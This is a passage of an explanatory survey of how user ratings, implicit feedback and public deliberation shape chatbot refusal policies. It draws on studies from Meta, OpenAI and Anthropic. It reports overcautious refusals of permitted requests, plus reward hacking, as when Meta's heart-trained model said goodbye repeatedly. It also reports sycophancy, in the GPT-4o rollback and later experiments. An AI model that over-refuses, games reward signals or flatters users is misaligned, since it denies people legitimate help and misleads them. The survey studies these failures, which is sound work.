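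The researchers also tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They used 45 neutral questions like those in the user study and 440 requests that look harmful on the surface. Each came with no motive, a benign one or a malicious one. Models often answered the neutral questions when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. They used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal.

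Finally, six reward models, one of them GPT-4o acting as a judge, scored all five kinds of reply. For neutral questions, they generally gave the highest scores to full or partial compliance, but to flat and explained refusals when the researchers added a malicious motive. They were less consistent on the harmful-looking requests, where two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of motive. Of the kinds of refusal, partial compliance often scored lowest. Users like it best, so training on these scores would push a system away from the refusals they prefer.

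### Why satisfaction is poor evidence that a reply should be allowed

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, most reward models changed their ranking of the replies when a request turned malicious, but the participants did not. The paper presents the mismatch between users and reward models as a gap for developers to close, but the mismatch is also a reason to doubt users' ratings as a guide to policy.

The participants rated the replies as the person who had made the request. Someone who wants to cause a dangerous reaction is more satisfied with a full answer, and the neighbours who might breathe the fumes don't rate it. Asking about ethics instead of satisfaction did not solve this problem. Full answers to malicious requests scored about 5.8 for ethical appropriateness, compared with 4.1 for flat refusals.

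Those ethics ratings may be more reasonable than they look. The researchers worded the questions neutrally and screened the replies for harmful content, so a "malicious" participant might have received an accurate account of how vaccines work. For the same reason, the study supports partial compliance for ambiguous, low-stakes requests, but it doesn't show how people would judge a vague or complete answer to a request for weapon instructions. The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in it.

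People can also give higher ratings to a response that conceals something. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although partial compliance is deliberately vague and hides that something is missing.

Satisfaction is better evidence for choosing between replies that the policy already permits. Once a company has decided on other grounds that a full answer is too risky, ratings can help it find the least frustrating way to decline. The company should still require the system to say when it has held something back.

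### When to ask and when to guess

A permitted reply that most users like can still fail to suit many others. In PRISM's US sample, Kirk and colleagues found that people shown the best-liked model alongside three random others had only a 45 per cent chance of rating it highest. A system can handle these differences by guessing what each user wants or by asking. But asking takes effort, and guesses usually reflect the majority's taste.

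Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. In their model, users fall into two camps with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their camp's taste on any given detail with probability p. The user's benefit is:

benefit = n − k − B

Here n is the number of details in the reply, k is the number of questions the system asks, and B is the number of details it guesses wrong. Each question carries the same penalty as one wrong guess.

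Suppose a battle scene has ten such details, including whether to show wounds and whether the soldiers swear. One camp of users likes gritty scenes, and an equally large camp likes restrained ones. If the system asks nothing, it gets half the details right, for a benefit of 5. If it asks about one detail and uses the answer to guess the other nine, the expected benefit is 9 × [(1 − p)² + p²]. Asking is much better when p is 0.1, since the expected benefit is 7.4, but slightly worse when p is 0.4, since it falls to 4.7. The two options break even when p is one third. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer predicts the user's other preferences well enough.

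Camps of unequal size create a fairness problem. Suppose 90 per cent of users like restrained scenes, 10 per cent like gritty ones, and p is 0.05. A system that asks no questions will follow the majority, giving the larger camp a benefit of 9.5 and the smaller camp 0.5, for an average of 8.6. With one question, both camps would get about 8.1. A company that maximises average benefit will therefore not ask, and the novelist will get almost nothing she wanted.

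A company can avoid this by giving more weight to the users who are worst off. Park and colleagues tested the effect using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out which two kinds each person liked most, and each question counted against the user 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Asking four questions maximised the average benefit. As the worst-off users were given more weight, the best number rose to nine and then ten. Giving them more weight does not always mean asking more questions, though. In the theoretical model, a question counts against the user as much as a wrong guess, so asking about everything would leave every user with a benefit of zero.

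The model assumes that the distribution of tastes is known to the system and that questions bother everyone equally. It also assumes that people answer truthfully, which is reasonable for matters of taste. The novelist has no reason to lie about how graphic her scene should be, and the system can safely act on either answer. But if a system asks why someone wants weapon instructions, a person who means harm can claim to be writing a novel.

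## What can be learned from how people use a deployed system?

Once a company has released a system, it can learn from users without asking them to rate outputs. People click, complain, try again or leave, and the company can store these actions as interaction data. These users are making real requests rather than playing a role. But because the company hasn't asked them a question, it has to work out what each action means.

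Here is what the novelist might do after receiving a refusal or a toned-down battlefield scene, and how a developer could label each action.

| Signal | Possible label | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Bad reply | She accepts the content but finds the prose flat |
| Thumbs-up or heart | Good reply | She is ending the conversation politely |
| Regenerating the reply | Worse than the version she keeps | She wants two versions to compare |
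| Rephrasing the request | Failed reply | She is trying to get round a correct refusal |
| Continuing | Engaging reply | She is arguing with the system |
| Leaving | Failed reply | She has what she needed |
| Written complaint | Faulty reply, with a reason | She has misjudged the cause |

Developers usually turn such actions into yes-or-no labels and train a model to predict them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Each model gives a probability, p, and training reduces this penalty:

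penalty = −[s × ln p + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

Here s is 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not. If the model gives a reply a 20 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, the penalty is 1.61 if the user clicks and 0.22 if not. Over many replies, the penalty is lowest when the predictions match how often users click. A developer can then use the predictions, which estimate only how likely a click is, to compare new versions of the system, pick replies as training examples, or provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

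### Few users click, and silence is ambiguous

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. In about 36,000 turns, the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down only about 200 times, or in 0.6 per cent of turns. Anyone who relies on these ratings therefore hears from a very small, self-selected group.

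To get more data, the researchers had a language model classify the tone of each message that followed a reply. For example, "This doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" would count against the reply before it. The model found a positive or negative tone in about 8 per cent of turns, and roughly seven in eight of these were negative. Its labels matched those of human raters in 75 per cent of a sample. Developers who sent more negative messages were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15). Tone measures what users perceive, as Nam and colleagues point out, so a correct answer can still get an angry response.

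Most users neither click nor comment, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why counting this silence as dislike misleads developers. In their model, a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to act. Suppose 60 per cent of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 90 per cent like a short story and 2 per cent of those copy it. The company records copies of 30 per cent of the answers and 1.8 per cent of the stories. If it counts silence as dislike, it will wrongly conclude that almost everyone dislikes the stories.

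Their correction estimates the chance that the user liked each reply and the chance that the user would act. They tested it on existing rating datasets, hiding some labels to imitate silence. On one safety dataset, the corrected reward model explained 79 per cent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55 per cent for a model that counted silence as dislike. Real users may not behave like the simulation, and the method assumes that users copy only replies they like.

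### Feedback inside the conversation

Users often use their next message to say what was wrong with a response. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined chatbot logs from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS, where people were mainly comparing models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, sorting feedback into praise and four kinds of criticism: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting an error, and asking for missing information.

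More than half of the messages in the later parts of conversations contained feedback, and little of it was praise. But such messages are difficult to collect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in both collections. They were about equally common before praise, before criticism and in a random sample, so Liu and colleagues conclude that users react mostly to poor answers rather than to refusals. This is weak evidence that refusals don't bother people, because each sample of 1,000 turns contained at most a few dozen refusals, and a user who gave up after a refusal left no next message to analyse. The researchers also identified refusals by grouping similar replies, which would probably miss partial refusals,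 such as a softened battle scene.

Praise was the riskier signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising models for not refusing improper requests. Some LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewards every praised reply would therefore reward some violations of the content policy.

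Criticism was also hard to train on. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies using what the users had said, then trained a small model, Vicuna, on the results. With the LMSYS data, Vicuna's score rose from 6.09 to 6.68 on a benchmark of 80 short questions but fell from 26.0 to 24.5 on a harder benchmark. Training on replies that the stronger model wrote without seeing the criticism raised the score on the harder benchmark to 28.7.

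### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta has also trained its general assistant, Meta AI, directly on a positive signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about 0.1 per cent of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this reaction partly because it was linked to loyalty. If a new user gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. People who already like a product may click more hearts, so this doesn't show that replies that earn hearts keep people coming back.

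The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The test used three versions that differed only in how much weight hearts had in training.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
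|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. To get it, Meta changed the tone of everyone's replies, which became more cheerful and included about half as many follow-up questions. Because users often put a heart on a goodbye, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Developers use the term reward hacking when a system scores well in a way that doesn't serve the purpose of the score.

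The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter the problem. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. A company that trains on user approval needs an independent way to judge refusals, or the training will gradually eliminate them.

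### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

The CharacterFlywheel team got that judgement from trained annotators. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it built 15 generations of the model behind Meta's characters, seven before the public launch and eight after. For each generation, the team sampled conversations, had annotators compare and rewrite replies, trained reward models on their choices, and used those reward models to train the next generation. The team wanted people to chat more regularly and to chat more overall. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement, raising how regularly people chatted by up to 8.8 per cent and how much they chatted by up to 19.4 per cent.

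The team changed the questions it put to annotators over time, but always asked whether a reply was a false refusal. In tests on users' conversations, false refusals fell from over 20 per cent of replies to under 5 per cent. In conversations with staff and contractors, they peaked above 30 per cent in the fifth and sixth generations and ended at about 20 per cent. Nie and colleagues attribute these swings to overcautious safety tuning, which they say later generations corrected.

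The large fall in false refusals on users' conversations suggests that asking about over-refusal directly can help to reduce it. But the rates come from automated checks, so they depend on how well software recognises a false refusal. They also measure only false refusals, so a model that never refused anything would score zero.

The twelfth generation, V12, failed even though the main reward model was trained on data from annotators. On users' conversations, the reward model scored V12's reply higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, whereas successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of such comparisons. On internal conversations, V12 won only 43.7 per cent. In the A/B test, users' regularity barely changed and the amount of chatting fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had pushed V12 towards replies that the reward model overrated, including many with emojis. The team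 now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

Models that predicted users' own clicks were less trustworthy still. Nie and colleagues found four biases:

- Delayed feedback: users skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and click on the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Ending bias: users often click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
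- Uneven ratios: different activities, such as romantic role-play and image requests, attract different mixes of positive and negative clicks. The model can therefore score a reply by recognising the activity.
- Earlier turns: the model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the latest reply.

The first of these would hurt the novelist, because "How graphic should the wounds be?" might be the most useful reply she could get, but it would get few clicks. The third could distort a content policy more broadly. If people who request violent stories click thumbs-down more often for any reason, a model could learn to give violent stories lower scores, however well the system handles them.

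Because of these biases and the V12 failure, the team decided not to use click predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It kept the predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, but only to help rank the system's candidate replies when selecting training examples.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a more direct role in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. In April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

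The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

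Before the release, OpenAI's own tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

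The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could in future block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, offer a choice of personalities, and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on its defaults.

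Neither statement compares the update with and without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. The failure of the A/B test is easier to interpret. The test measured whether people liked the new model, and apparently they did. OpenAI then treated their approval as evidence that the model was following the Model Spec.

### Why users approve of sycophantic replies

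Experiments published since then suggest that the reaction to GPT-4o was not a fluke. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In an experiment reported in their 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they had been right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship with the other person, who had no way to rate the chatbot.

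*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked at the reasons for this approval. In the study, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

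The same researchers ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, and its results raise a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. Users of the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed, and they consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did. A company that measured satisfaction with the chatbot over the three weeks would therefore still have favoured the sycophantic version, even though its users reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

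Users seem to reward sycophancy only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave 200 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini for discussions of policy questions. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, it ended up correct 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the unmodified model and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants rated it lowest for respect and satisfaction, with a satisfaction score about 0.6 points below the unmodified model's on a five-point scale. They rated the two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the unmodified model, which was already fairly agreeable.

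The instructions changed the models' tone as well as their willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the bluntness rather than the disagreement. If so, a company could raise the accurate model's ratings by making it more tactful. Until it knows, it should not conclude from low ratings that people don't want accuracy, especially since truthfulness was the most common request in the open answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed.

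### What complaints and audits show about refusals

Thumbs-down clicks can mislead a developer who is looking for over-refusals, because some people dislike even a correct refusal, as the ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* showed. Suppose that a chatbot refuses 1,000 requests, and that under its content policy 900 of the refusals are correct and 100 are mistaken. If 5 per cent of correctly refused users and 20 per cent of wrongly refused users click thumbs-down, the correct refusals receive 45 clicks and the mistaken ones receive 20.

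| Refusals | Number | Thumbs-down | No click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Mistaken | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

Users who are wrongly refused are four times as likely to complain as users who are correctly refused, but 45 of the 65 complaints concern correct refusals. If the company trained the system to avoid every refusal that drew a complaint, it would undo 45 correct decisions to fix 20 mistakes. The other 80 mistakes would go unnoticed because they drew no complaints.

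Complaints are still useful for deciding which refusals to review first. A refusal with a thumbs-down has a 31 per cent chance of being a mistake, compared with 10 per cent for refusals in general, so reviewers who start with complaints will find mistakes about three times as fast. But the company can't treat the number of complaints as a measure of over-refusal. If complaints rose from 65 to 125, half of all refusals might now be mistaken, or the system might be no worse and users might have become twice as willing to click, perhaps because a group had organised a campaign.

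To measure over-refusal, the company needs people to read a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody complained about, and judge each one against the policy. If reviewers find 20 mistakes in a random sample of 200, the company can estimate that 10 per cent of its refusals are mistaken, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The audit also reveals how often each group clicks. With the click rates in the example, the company could then estimate the share of mistakes from complaints alone:

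share mistaken = (complaint rate − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05)

For a complaint rate of 6.5 per cent, the formula gives 10 per cent. It works only while users' clicking habits stay the same, so the company has to repeat the audit from time to time.

Reviewers need to see the whole conversation, because the novelist may have explained her book several messages before the refusal. They should also sample replies that the system did not record as refusals, or they will miss scenes that it toned down and dangerous answers that it should not have given.

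These methods involve strangers reading users' private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Refused requests may be especially sensitive, since they can involve sex, self-harm or crime. Nie and colleagues report that Meta screens conversations for identifying details before annotators see them. But a detailed account of a divorce can identify someone even if it includes no names, and removing more detail may remove the context needed to judge whether a refusal was right. Asking users for permission protects them better, but those who agree may make different requests from those who don't.

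The company can at least limit how many people read conversations and how many conversations they read. A few hundred refusals are enough for an overall estimate even if millions of people use the system, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of users. Rare kinds of request, such as war fiction, need separate samples.

Even a perfect audit takes the policy as given, so it can't show whether the rule on gore should make an exception for fiction.

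## How are many people's judgements turned into written rules?

An audit can show how often a system breaks its content policy, but changing the policy requires someone to edit its text. The people whose views a company collects seldom do this themselves. They rank replies, vote on statements or hold discussions, and someone else drafts a rule to fit the results.

Many rules can fit the same results. Suppose most people rank the novelist's full battlefield scene above the toned-down one. The new rule could allow graphic violence in fiction, or it could allow graphic violence whenever an adult asks for it. Both fit the ranking, but only the second would allow an adult's request for gore with no story.

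### OpenAI's exercise of August 2025

OpenAI has tried to go all the way from individual rankings to edits of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each of them reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, give further details of the procedure:

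1. The researchers generated requests that raise questions of value, such as whether universal basic income would help the US economy. They based them on parts of the Model Spec that people could reasonably dispute, including the rules on political manipulation and on erotica and gore.
2. The participant saw four replies to each request. Three represented different opinions about how best to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.
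3. The participant ranked the four replies and explained the ranking.
4. The participant rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply, from −10 (the reply should avoid this) to 10 (the reply should do this), and could add more.

To find out where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and instructed it to rank the same replies by the rules alone. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

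The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, because a random ranking would then score 50 per cent. Four replies make six pairs. If everyone agrees on which reply is worst, they agree on three of those pairs, and 60 per cent agreement on the other three gives 80 per cent overall.

The model's rankings also reflect the Model Spec imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges that the model was previously trained on human preference data, which probably affects how it interprets the rules. Its rankings may therefore match people's partly because it has learnt what people like. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the replies without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be weak evidence about the rules themselves.

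### Drafting by machine and by hand

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed edits. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and written explanations, then proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker used each amended version to rank the same replies, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought these rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran this process once with large batches of conversations and once with single conversations, and the two sets of proposals overlapped substantially.

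In the researcher-led version, a person read the participants' judgements and then proposed changes. A reasoning model checked whether the written explanations supported the intention behind each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the system to recognise an indirect expression of suicidal intent. But the automated process can read explanations from a million participants, which is too many for one person. OpenAI worries, however, that a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy because people find it harder to follow.

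The automated method tests whether a new sentence changes the ranker's decisions, so it can reject wording that sounds good but has no effect. But it can't distinguish between rules that produce the same rankings, such as the two possible rules on graphic violence. Participants' explanations could show which rule they have in mind, since someone who writes "it's a novel" is applying a different rule from someone who writes "he's an adult". The researcher-led method uses those explanations but doesn't test whether a model would apply the new sentence as intended. A company could combine the methods by drafting a rule from the explanations and then testing it on requests the drafter hasn't seen.

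Neither method shows that participants would approve the new rule. OpenAI concedes that finding out would require asking them about the change and its consequences, which it did not do.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it declined

After the proposals were drafted, OpenAI's staff weighed them against the company's safety policy, practical constraints and changes already under way. They distinguished clarifications, which fit the existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority.

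OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, reproduces one adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Readers might have wondered whether a speech for a named candidate counted as general. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes this wording and gives a persuasive speech for "Candidate X" as an example of a permitted reply.

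Two other passages in the October version match the exercise's findings and probably came from it, though OpenAI does not attribute them to it in the document. In one, OpenAI tells the model to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, such as a user's remark that everyone might be better off if they went away. The other is an example in which the model agrees to write a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexuality or gender identity, is outdated and harmful.

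OpenAI declined two proposals that had substantial support. According to OwnYourAI, many participants favoured more tailored political content, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It said the second fitted its intentions but needed more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the same account of both decisions.

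An example in the October Model Spec shows why tailored persuasion is hard to judge from a single conversation. A 41-year-old father of two daughters, who is thinking of voting for Candidate X and cares about AI policy, asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him information on his interests and the general case for the other candidate, but not an argument tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule against tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Someone ranking replies to the father would have good reason to prefer the tailored argument, since he asked for it and seems sincere, but the ranking would not account for everyone else who could send the same message.

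Tailored persuasion can also do harm when nobody lies about who they are. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives the example of a model that faithfully helps its user win votes for a party and, under competitive pressure, might develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still forbids using its tools to write campaign messages tailored to particular people or groups, even if a person checks each message first.

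OpenAI did not adopt the two proposals, noting that participants had judged replies in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example, or considering mass political targeting. But participants hadn't considered wider effects when they judged the replies behind the adopted changes either. OpenAI could reasonably defend this apparent inconsistency by saying that a clarification needs less evidence, because the company already accepts the principle, while lifting a ban could cause harm that the study couldn't detect. That defence also means that the exercise did more to improve the wording of OpenAI's principles than to test whether the public shares them.

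### Turning individual criteria into a rubric

OpenAI released the participants' answers in August 2025. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published CoVal, a cleaned and reorganised dataset built from the criteria that participants had rated and written. It contains 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Criteria are closer to written rules than rankings are, because a criterion such as "warn the user about the legal risks" can be used as an instruction without further interpretation.

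The full version keeps an average of 15.4 criteria per request, including ones that conflict. For the core version, a language model, with human review, rewrote negative criteria as positive instructions, merged duplicates and selected up to four of the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other.

This selection can settle a disagreement without recording it. One request in the dataset is for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants favoured a criterion that limited the answer to those advantages, with no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Others wanted the reply to point out the drawbacks for women. The core version includes an instruction to mention how polygyny affects gender equality, but omits the limit. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

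The full version has a different problem, which comes from the formula for scoring a reply. Each criterion that the reply meets contributes:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest score any reply could get. Suppose 16 people give "show the wounds" an average rating of 6. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, the criterion contributes 12 points. If one participant writes in "mention the smell of the battlefield" and rates it 9, that criterion contributes 9 points. OpenAI did not show written-in criteria to other participants, so one person's idea counts for three-quarters as much as an idea 16 people supported.

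To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For 140 of the requests, a language model took the reply the crowd liked best and rewrote it twice, once to meet more of the participants' criteria and once to make it more helpful and clearer in general. Participants then ranked the original and the two rewrites.

When two replies had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores were better at predicting the combined ranking of everyone who judged a request, matching it on about 75 per cent of pairs for both versions of CoVal. This is expected because combining many rankings evens out individual tastes. A rule based on these criteria would describe the group's preferences fairly well but would be a rather poor description of what many of its members prefer.

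CoVal also contains evidence about what people want from a refusal. In one request, a user asks how to adopt a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. Two versions of GPT-5 refused, but only one met the criteria of explaining the legal penalties and recommending an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. Participants' judgements can therefore help a company write rules about how to refuse, even when it isn't reconsidering whether to refuse.

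Hitzig and colleagues scored five models, and an internal version of GPT-5 that more often complies with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, by contrast, participants favoured full answers even to malicious requests. But they were rating replies to their own requests, while the participants in Hitzig and colleagues' OpenAI study were judging replies to a hypothetical user. A company writing a rule for everyone has some reason to prefer judgements about a hypothetical user.

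### Writing and voting on principles

OpenAI's participants judged examples, and others worked out the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, in which 1,002 American adults themselves proposed general principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

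Participants used Polis, an online platform where people respond "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to short statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, including one opposing censorship, even of potentially harmful content. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

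The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles could not achieve. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. This left 275 statements.

A simple majority vote would have let a large group outvote a smaller one on every statement. The researchers therefore used a score called group-aware consensus. The software first sorts participants into groups according to how they voted, regardless of their age, politics or other characteristics. In this exercise it found two groups. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees, then multiplies the estimates together:

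consensus score = product over all groups of (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

A "pass" counts as a vote but not as agreement. The added 1 and 2 keep each group's estimate close to one half until enough people have voted. The table compares two invented statements in a population with groups of 800 and 200 people.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
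|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 720 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 = 0.18 |
| Y | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 60% | 481/802 × 121/202 = 0.36 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores twice as high because X has so little support in the small group. The score protects a minority only if the software puts its members in a group of their own. If novelists were 2 per cent of participants and voted like everyone else on most statements, the software would put them in a larger group, and their objection to a rule on gore would hardly affect the rule's score.

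Neither X nor Y would have been accepted, because the lowest score that qualified was 0.723. The researchers arrived at this cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. If two groups support a statement equally, about 85 per cent of each must agree with it for it to qualify, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.723.

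Huang and colleagues chose that threshold to match the length of Anthropic's document, so that the two constitutions would be comparable and training would be more likely to work. They didn't base it on a view about how much agreement a rule should have. The threshold was also close to the median score of 0.70, so many statements only just passed or failed. The 275 statements received at most about 140 votes each on average. If those votes came equally from both groups, the margin of error for a score of 0.723 would be about 0.10 either way, and a different sample of Americans would probably have produced a noticeably different list.

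Participants agreed on most statements. For the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. But many statements were as broad as "AI should be respectful", and requiring agreement across groups favours broad statements over specific ones. This is a drawback for content policy, because two people who both want respectful AI could easily disagree about whether the novelist's scene is respectful to the dead. OpenAI aims for the opposite in its Model Spec, which it says "should sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and wants rules clear enough for two readers to agree on whether a reply breaks them.

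A rule that divides the groups doesn't get into the constitution. When someone makes a request that the missing rule would have covered, the model's response depends on the other principles and on the rest of its training, which the participants didn't choose.

### Did the public's principles change the model?

To train a model on the principles, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, an AI model uses such instructions to compare pairs of replies, and its choices replace many of the human judgements used in RLHF.

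The rewording was meant to be minimal, but it turns a prohibition, "The AI should not do X", into an instruction to choose the reply that does X least. Such a principle only ranks the available replies, as human raters do when they choose between two.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the helpfulness data and the number of training steps. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to encourage good behaviour rather than discourage bad behaviour.

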